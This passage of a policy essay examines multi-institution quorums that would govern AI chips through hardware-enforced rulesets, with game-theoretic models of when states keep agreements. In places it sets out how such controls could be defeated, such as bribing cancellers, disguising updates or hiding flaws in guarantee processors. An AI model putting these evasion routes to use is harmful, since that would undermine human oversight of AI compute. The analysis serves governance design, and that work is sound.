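It is hard to choose who should be able to cancel an approved action. If five of seven members have corruptly approved it, only two honest members remain, so a cancellation rule that relies on the same seven can require at most two signatures. But then two compromised members could cancel every action, whereas it would take three to block one by refusing to sign. The members could instead appoint a separate group to cancel actions, but that would give an adversary another target.

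An adversary may not need to control that group, because it can pay some members to do nothing. L2BEAT's *Stages update* describes this attack on a rollup whose 13-member council needed ten signatures to reverse a fraudulent result. A corrupt operator could bribe four members not to act, submit the false result, wait seven days and take the money. If all 13 had to sign, one bribe would be enough. A high threshold therefore weakens a cancelling group, although it strengthens an approving one. When ENS raised its threshold from four of eight to five, it made wrongful cancellation harder but reduced the number of members an attacker must neutralise from five to four. Inaction is also easier to excuse than a signature, since an official can claim to have missed the warning.

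A captured cancelling group can do serious damage too. ENS acknowledges that attackers who controlled its council could cancel every proposal, including one to remove them. The remedy is that the council's powers expire on a set date, but this nearly left ENS without the council's protection. In June 2026 the co-founder Nick Johnson, who was estimated to control about half of the delegated votes, blocked the council's renewal because he objected to the proposed members, according to The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council*. Voters approved a new council in July, days before the old one's powers ended. Johnson wrote the proposal and sits on the new council, so the person with the most influence over which proposals pass also helps decide which to cancel.

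Pausing a system can cause the same problem as cancelling an action. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* discusses Scroll, a rollup where a small group could halt the network indefinitely and only a majority of the council could restart it. A blocking minority could therefore have kept the network frozen. Scroll responded by letting a minority of the council restart it.

Delay also slows urgent repairs to a rule. An AI quorum could let new restrictions take effect immediately and delay only new permissions. This would suit most emergencies, but a corrupt quorum could then switch off a rival's chips without warning.

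### Stages and caps

A quorum can approve an action in stages. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could require safety tests at regular intervals during training and stop the run if a test is missing or shows a dangerous ability. Similarly, a quorum could approve only part of a training run, or let a small group use a model before deciding whether to release its weights.

Stages help most against deception and honest mistakes, because the members learn something between votes. They help much less against lasting bribery or capture, since the same five members can approve every stage. Stages also give safe work more chances to be refused. In the earlier illustration, where each honest member wrongly refuses 10% of the time, a safe request passes a single vote about 97% of the time. It would pass five independent votes about 88% of the time, and ten about 77%.

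A cap limits how much an approval can release, however many members sign. Chandra and colleagues build one into their formula for an AI agent's computing budget:

β = D × min(Γ, ρ).

Here D is 1 if the vote passes and 0 if it fails, ρ is the amount of computing that the level of support would justify, and Γ is a safety ceiling on the computing the agent can receive, however strong the support. The voters cannot change the ceiling, so whoever certifies it becomes very powerful and needs protection against the same bribes and threats.

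A limit offers little protection if the quorum it restrains can also raise it. Drift had withdrawal limits, but the attackers who took over its administration relaxed them.

Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. A developer could train several smaller models under the cap and combine them. Petrie and colleagues expect this to reduce performance, so a cap would still help if its designers allowed for this workaround. Ansari thinks metering computation on the chip still needs research and development. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that could be adapted, but they were designed for debugging and would be the weakest option against someone determined to cheat.

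### Actions that no quorum may authorise

Some actions might be dangerous enough to forbid whatever the members decide. Chandra and colleagues include a condition that prevents an agent outside its certified limits from running, even with unanimous support. In theory, this is the strongest protection here because it would work against a fully corrupt quorum.

The executor can enforce only what its designers can define precisely. A chip might be able to block any run above a certain size, or the transfer of a large model to an unprotected device, but it could not recognise "a system that will escape human control". Petrie and colleagues also note that chips can't detect who ultimately benefits from a computation.

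A permanent ban on certain rules would be harder still. The chip would need a bottom layer of software that nobody could update, to inspect every new ruleset and reject any that contained a forbidden rule. Engineers would have to make that layer almost perfect the first time. They would also need a language for writing rules that was flexible enough to be useful but simple enough to check for hidden tricks. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a ban on rules that favour particular states, an idea that is easy to understand but very difficult to put into code. Petrie and colleagues add that the people with the power to set the rules may not want to limit their own power.

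A permanent ban can also turn out to be wrong. If researchers later found that a forbidden kind of training was needed to repair a dangerous model, the institutions could not authorise it, even if all of them were honest and agreed to it.

### A stricter threshold for changing the rules

The rules for changing members, thresholds and procedures should be at least as strict as those for authorising the most dangerous action. For example, if that action needed five signatures and a membership change needed six, admitting an ally to complete the quorum would be harder than corrupting five existing members.

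*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests requiring different levels of approval for different changes. Replacing a chip's whole rule system might take a large majority, while adjusting a number within an agreed range might take a smaller one. An update could also change who may approve later updates, and this power needs the most protection. The design is straightforward to program, but the chips to run it don't exist yet.

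An adversary might still disguise a major change as a minor one, much as Bybit's attackers disguised a takeover as a transfer. The executor should therefore examine the update itself to decide which threshold applies, and use the stricter one if that is unclear.

Strict rules for expelling members also protect compromised ones. If expulsion takes six of seven signatures, two compromised members can keep each other in place indefinitely. Excluding the accused member from the vote would help against a single compromised member, but it would also make it easier for a corrupt majority to remove honest members one by one. It might be better to let the other members quickly suspend a suspect key, keep the number of required signatures the same, and let the state or bloc concerned choose a replacement. The suspended member could then not approve anything, and its suspension would not lower the threshold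 for an adversary.

### Baseline rulesets and ratchets

Petrie and colleagues describe a baseline ruleset that a chip falls back on when its current rules expire. They compare it to a bill of rights because no later vote could take away its permissions. The ruleset might allow any computation on a small enough group of chips, if their outside connections were too slow for them to join a larger system. It might also allow workloads that an authority had already signed as safe, such as running a particular model with its safeguards in place.

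A generous baseline mainly protects against wrongful refusal and abusive restrictions. A bloc could no longer shut down everyone's hospitals and businesses by withholding a signature, so there would be less to gain from taking control of the quorum. Aarne and Petrie think such a baseline might also remove the need for extensions of old rulesets, which have the weaknesses described earlier.

But nobody has built such a baseline, and it would be hard to correct. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that engineers could not repair a security flaw in it without the chip owners' cooperation. The level is also hard to choose, because a high baseline permits too much and a low one protects almost nobody. The list of permanently safe workloads would be especially attractive to an adversary, because a corrupt quorum that added one dangerous model to it would grant a permission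 that no later vote could withdraw.

A design that only allows rules to be loosened also protects owners from abusive restrictions. Aarne and Petrie point out that it wouldn't need a special mechanism, because owners who could decline updates would install only those that gave them new options.

This kind of ratchet, however, is the wrong protection against corrupt approval, because it stops a compromised quorum from tightening the rules but makes any loosening permanent. Owners could also refuse a fix for a flaw that let them break the rules. A ratchet that allowed only tighter restrictions would prevent corrupt permissions, but it could leave everyone stuck with a mistaken or abusive rule. A quorum worried about both risks would probably do better with delays and expiry dates.

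### An executor that no single party controls

These features are useless if one party can make the executor ignore them. Schrock requires the executor to repeat every check without trusting whoever collected the signatures, and outsiders can rerun the checks later. This works if the software's owner wants to obey the rules, but a government might want to break into the chips in its own data centres to bypass the checks.

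Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A secret weakness in one processor would then be useless unless the other shared it. The part that compares the outputs would also need protection, perhaps by several nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they believed the two blocs would not collude.

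The second processor might raise security from, say, 5% to 10% of the system's cost. More seriously, either bloc could disable the device by making its own processor disagree. Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for its rival's chips, so that both have a reason to make them strong. They reject the same exchange for guarantee processors because a bloc could hide a flaw that let it restrict its rival's chips.

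Inspectors would have to watch the factories as well. Aarne and Petrie propose taking about one finished device in a thousand for detailed testing. If an adversary had slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the chance of testing at least one would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Random tests would have only about a 10% chance of detecting the tampering if 100 devices were altered, and a 0.1% chance if one were. They are therefore fairly good at catching a plan to run a huge secret training project, which needs many chips, but poor at stopping the theft of a finished model, which might need only one.

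Ansari notes that a guarantee processor is easier to protect than many separate parts, but creates a single point of failure. Another design spreads thousands of small locks across the chip, and each lock needs regular authorisation. By one estimate, 10,000 locks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area, though each would be physically exposed. Both designs need research and development, and nobody has built a version of either that could withstand a hostile government.

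### Features against failures

| Feature | Main failure it limits | What can still defeat it | Main cost | Built? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures from each bloc | A few blocs supplying the whole quorum | A weakness that crosses blocs | More groups can block | Partly, in cryptocurrency |
| Separate evidence and advisers | Deception through one report | A false source that nobody else checks | Time, money and wider access to secrets | Proof of concept |
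| Distinct people and keys | One person or key counting twice | Two institutions with the same master | Careful enrolment | Yes, in software |
| Approval bound to one action | Altered or reused approvals | A misleading description of that action | Independent tools to read requests | Yes, in software |
| Expiry of approvals | Slow collection of signatures | A well-prepared attack | Honest members may miss the deadline | Yes |
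| Renewal of keys and officers | Compromise that builds up over time | Capture of a whole institution | Risky handovers | Yes |
| Recorded refusals | Dissent that goes unnoticed | A new request when the dissenter is away | Exposure to retaliation | Specified |
| Review-time records | Rubber-stamping | Waiting before signing | Monitoring of officials | Specified |
| Delay period with cancellation | Corrupt approval that somebody notices in time | Cancellers who do nothing | Slower repairs and wrongful cancellation | Yes, in cryptocurrency |
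| Staged execution | Deception that early results expose | Members who stay compromised | More chances to stop safe work | Not for an AI quorum |
| Caps | Large-scale harm from one approval | Small but dangerous work, or splitting | Loss of useful large projects | Not securely on AI chips |
| Forbidden actions | Catastrophes defined in advance, even with a corrupt quorum | Harm that nobody can define precisely | Mistakes are hard to correct | No |
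| Stricter threshold for rule changes | Takeover through membership or procedure | A major change disguised as a minor one | Bad members are harder to remove | Not on AI chips |
| Baseline ruleset | Shutdowns and abusive restrictions | A dangerous workload permanently listed as safe | Flaws that nobody can reliably repair | No |
| Ratchet towards permission | Abusive new restrictions | Corrupt loosening, which becomes permanent | No way to respond to new dangers | No |
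| Jointly controlled executor | One party bypassing the quorum | Collusion between the builders | Extra hardware and a risk of sabotage | No |

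## Is a quorum safer than the alternatives?

A quorum is slow, costly and corruptible, so it is worth building only if the simpler alternatives are worse. Developers and governments could each decide for themselves, as they mostly do now. One authority could decide for everybody. Or rival states could check on one another without giving any group control over the chips. A quorum is much better than separate decisions at preventing a mistaken release, and probably better than a single authority when the action is irreversible. Its advantage over mutual checking is far less clear.

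### When each actor decides alone

If any one of several actors can take a step that affects everybody, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not. Austin expected little harm, but the rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

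The curse doesn't require bad motives. Suppose each of N actors wants only what is good for everyone, but has a chance p of mistaking a harmful step for a beneficial one. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the harm is as large as a typical error of judgement (one standard deviation), which makes p, each actor's chance of acting, about 16%. The chance that at least one acts is then 29% with two actors, 50% with four, 70% with seven and 97% with twenty.

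The same assumptions show how different rules would perform with seven actors, facing either that harmful step or one that is beneficial by the same amount:

| Who decides | Harmful step goes ahead | Beneficial step goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the seven | 70% | Almost 100% |
| One fixed authority | 16% | 84% |
| Four of seven | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| Five of seven | 0.16% | 92% |
| All seven | Less than 0.001% | 30% |

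Requiring unanimity reverses the curse, because the most pessimistic actor then decides. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The table also assumes that the actors err independently. If all seven always judged alike, it would make no difference who decided.

Actors who understand the curse can reduce it without voting, by acting only when a step looks clearly beneficial. In another of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, an actor should act only if it estimates a benefit of at least 0.54 standard deviations when one other actor could also take the step, or at least 1 standard deviation when three others could. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise argues that whether agents are subject to the curse depends on how they reason. But these are models of actors who care only about the common good.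 An AI developer that holds back may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government may fear losing a war.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that independent action has often served people well, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues doubt whether history supports their case for restraint. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the people who had access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential to authority for other reasons. The objection seems strongest for disclosures like Ellsberg's. A quorum could control the release of model weights while leaving people free to expose wrongdoing, including a corrupt approval.

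A quorum can lift the unilateralist's curse only among actors it can stop. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that dangerous capabilities may come to need less computing power, which would let more actors break an agreement. They call the level of computing power below which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". Once dangerous capabilities need less than that, the number of actors deciding alone grows again, however honest the quorum's members are.

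### One authority

A single authority also avoids the curse, because only one judgement counts. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a rule that the tallest person decides. This rule removes the group's bias towards action but exposes everybody to that person's mistakes. In the table, the harmful step is 100 times as likely under one authority as under a five-of-seven rule.

The main advantage of a single authority is speed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Seven institutions would have struggled to meet that quickly.

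The public knew which department was responsible, but outsiders could not tell whether it had acted well. The government had not published the order's legal basis. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a tester had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could find. Some people suspected retaliation, because the government was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic and reportedly planned no similar order for comparable models. Rozenshtein argues that if the government is going to switch models on and off, Congress should set standards and a process for doing so.

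By 1 July the government had relaxed the controls and Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Interest in this kind of power has continued. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* adds that in August the administration reportedly completed a framework for the most advanced models but declined to publish it.

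The government could reverse the June order because it was a restriction, but nobody could reverse a single authority's decision to publish a model's weights. An adversary who wanted that decision would need to compromise only one institution. In the earlier illustration, the risk of compromise was 5% for one institution and about 1% for a five-of-seven quorum, even when one cause could compromise every member. Compromises that went unnoticed for decades, or the cheap bribery that Dal Bó described, could erase the quorum's advantage.

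A single authority could therefore halt a dangerous system for a few weeks, while only a quorum could permit an irreversible action. If that authority were captured, it could disrupt operations, perhaps seriously if nothing limited repeated halts, but it could not approve a catastrophic action.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes a related comparison of advanced AI projects run by private companies, by one government, or by the United States and its allies together. Belfield ranks the allied project best for legitimacy, safety, peace, avoiding rivalry and preventing misuse, but last for feasibility. The national project ranks best for security but worst for preventing misuse, because it concentrates power in one government. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

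### Checking without control

Aarne and Petrie compare enforced rulesets with an agreement based only on verification. Under such an agreement, states would fit AI chips with hardware that can prove what the chips have been doing, but the hardware would not block anything. If a state broke the agreed rules or refused to provide proof, the others would retaliate, probably by abandoning the rules too.

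Aarne and Petrie think a verification agreement would probably be more stable than a ruleset that chips enforce, even though it looks weaker. Suppose one state secretly finds a flaw that frees most of its chips from an enforced ruleset. The other states' chips would still be restricted, and lifting those restrictions may take a long time, especially if the cheating state can veto any change. Under a verification agreement, the other states could use their chips without restriction as soon as they detected the cheating, so the cheating state would gain a much smaller lead.

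Verification also gives governments less power to abuse, because it adds no way to switch off anyone's chips. However, the agreement could collapse suddenly, because every state would still have huge numbers of unrestricted chips and could turn them all to forbidden work on the same day. Aarne and Petrie accept that an enforced ruleset would be better if breaking the rules for a few hours could bring catastrophe or decisive victory, though in April 2025 they did not find that especially plausible.

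### When would states keep an agreement?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival states to compare the options. If both keep the agreement, each receives a value of 1. If one breaks it, a race begins, and the model uses three quantities:

- U(W) is the value of winning the race, compared with 1 for continued cooperation.
- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both.
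- P(W | D) is the chance that the state that defects first wins, if there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. Cooperation is stable if defecting is worth less than 1:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1.

Suppose winning is worth 1.5, not defecting is worth 1, and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. Defecting is then worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. Aarne and Petrie give 0.74 in their appendix but 75% in their main text. At 75%, defecting is worth 1.0125, so it would be slightly better than not defecting. The difference between the two thresholds is tiny compared with the uncertainty about the inputs.

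Another slip matters more. Aarne and Petrie state that cooperation is stable whatever the defector's chance of winning if P(doom) is greater than 1/U(W). To check this, suppose the defector is certain to win unless there is a catastrophe, so that P(W | D) is 1. The inequality becomes U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, which gives

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W).

If winning is worth 1.5, the risk of catastrophe therefore has to exceed 33%, not 67%. The two formulas agree when winning is worth 2, but above 2 the printed one is too optimistic. If winning is worth 4 and the risk is 30%, defecting is worth 2.8 to a state that is sure of winning and 1.4 to one with an even chance, yet the printed condition implies that cooperation is safe.

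The correct inequality gives these limits on the defector's chance of winning:

| Value of winning | 10% risk of catastrophe | 30% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% | No limit |
| 2 | 56% | 71% | 100% |
| 3 | 37% | 48% | 67% |

If the limit is below 50%, a government is better off defecting even if it gains no head start. Stability therefore depends heavily on how much governments want to win, which no inspection can measure.

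The model helps explain why Aarne and Petrie favour verification. Suppose quick detection limits a defector's chance of winning to 55%, while a state that escaped an enforced ruleset would have a 90% chance. With a value of 1.5 and a 10% risk, defecting is worth about 0.74 under verification and 1.2 under the ruleset, so only the verification agreement is stable.

But the 90% applies only to a state that has already escaped. If a failed attempt always led to discovery and an even race, a state would do better to cooperate unless its attempt had at least a 60% chance of success. Strong hardware could therefore make an enforced ruleset stable too. If failed attempts usually went unnoticed, though, a state could keep trying with little risk.

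The model also treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the 74% limit would fall to 61%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which a catastrophe can be worse than losing. When the perceived harm of a catastrophe is high enough, both states prefer to pause whatever the other does, and when it is low enough, both race. In between, there can be cases where each state would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. Verification seems most useful in those cases, because it can supply some of the missing trust. In another case, the leading state pauses while the weaker one races to overtake it, and simply showing each state what the other is doing would not change that.

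A verification agreement can also weaken over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a 36-month pause in which states keep acquiring chips. A follower six months behind would at first need 12 months of secret work to catch the paused leader. After two years it would need only 5.7 months, so inspectors would have to detect cheating much faster. In Gan's main example, after month 18.9 the necessary monitoring costs more than either state gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents an agreement from starting. Gan chose the national values and monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts.

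In Gan's model, a two-month delay before the other state can restart its own work ends cooperation at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. Gan doesn't model enforced rulesets, but the same reasoning suggests that they have two opposing effects. Extra chips don't make a secret sprint quicker while the rules work, but once one state escapes them, the others can't respond until enough members sign a change.

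Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding stronger controls in stages. Verification could therefore come first even if states eventually wanted a quorum, and experience with verification might show whether they trusted the hardware enough to let it bind them.

Some states might rely on threats, which require no treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any state trying to dominate through AI must already expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by methods ranging from hidden tampering to missile strikes on data centres. But this lets any capable rival stop a project by force, so the unilateralist's curse applies to stopping projects instead of starting them. If seven rivals judged as independently as the actors in the first table, at least one would attack a beneficial project 70% of the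 time. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest verification and joint off-switches to make the standoff more stable. If several states had to agree before using such a switch, they would form a quorum for stopping AI instead of permitting it.

### Does a quorum create a new power?

A quorum might give its members a power to authorise harm that nobody held before, depending on what its approval does. In some designs, approval only removes a barrier, while in others it also provides the means to act.

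Suppose a company already has the chips, staff and data for a dangerous training run, and would certainly start it unless it was stopped. A quorum with a 5% chance of corruptly approving the run would prevent it 95% of the time, provided the executor worked. In the other 5%, the company would start the run, as it would have without a quorum.

Now suppose several governments pool their chips in one project that only a quorum can direct. If no member could have built the system alone, the same 5% chance of corrupt approval is a new risk. Belfield's allied project would create such a system, though it might still be safer than the rival national projects it replaced. A fair comparison would have to include the catastrophes those projects might have caused.

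A quorum that sets the rules for everyone's chips falls somewhere in between. It removes a barrier it created when it permits a training run, but it uses a new power when it restricts a rival's chips. Corrupt members could do both with one ruleset that lifts limits on their allies' chips and restricts everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting such systems to specialised AI chips and genuine threats to international security, but the second limit would be hard for a chip to check.

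Even a quorum that only removes barriers can leave the world worse off after a corrupt approval. A dangerous developer that might otherwise have had several competitors close behind may face none, because the others have obeyed the quorum's rules for years. Other institutions may also have dropped their own safeguards because they trusted the quorum.

A compromised quorum is more dangerous because its orders appear legitimate. Hitler's government wanted the Enabling Act partly for the appearance of legality. Engineers who would refuse one politician's order to release a dangerous model might obey the same order if five respected institutions had signed it. A rival government might hesitate to intervene for the same reason. There is no direct evidence of how strong this effect would be for AI. An honest quorum would also need some legitimacy for anyone to accept its decisions.

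Designers could reduce the problem by making an approval a permission instead of an order. A developer with five signatures would still be free to stop, would remain liable for the harm it caused, and could not punish an engineer for refusing to take part. These protections depend on people having a chance to refuse, so they would do little if the fifth signature started the action automatically.
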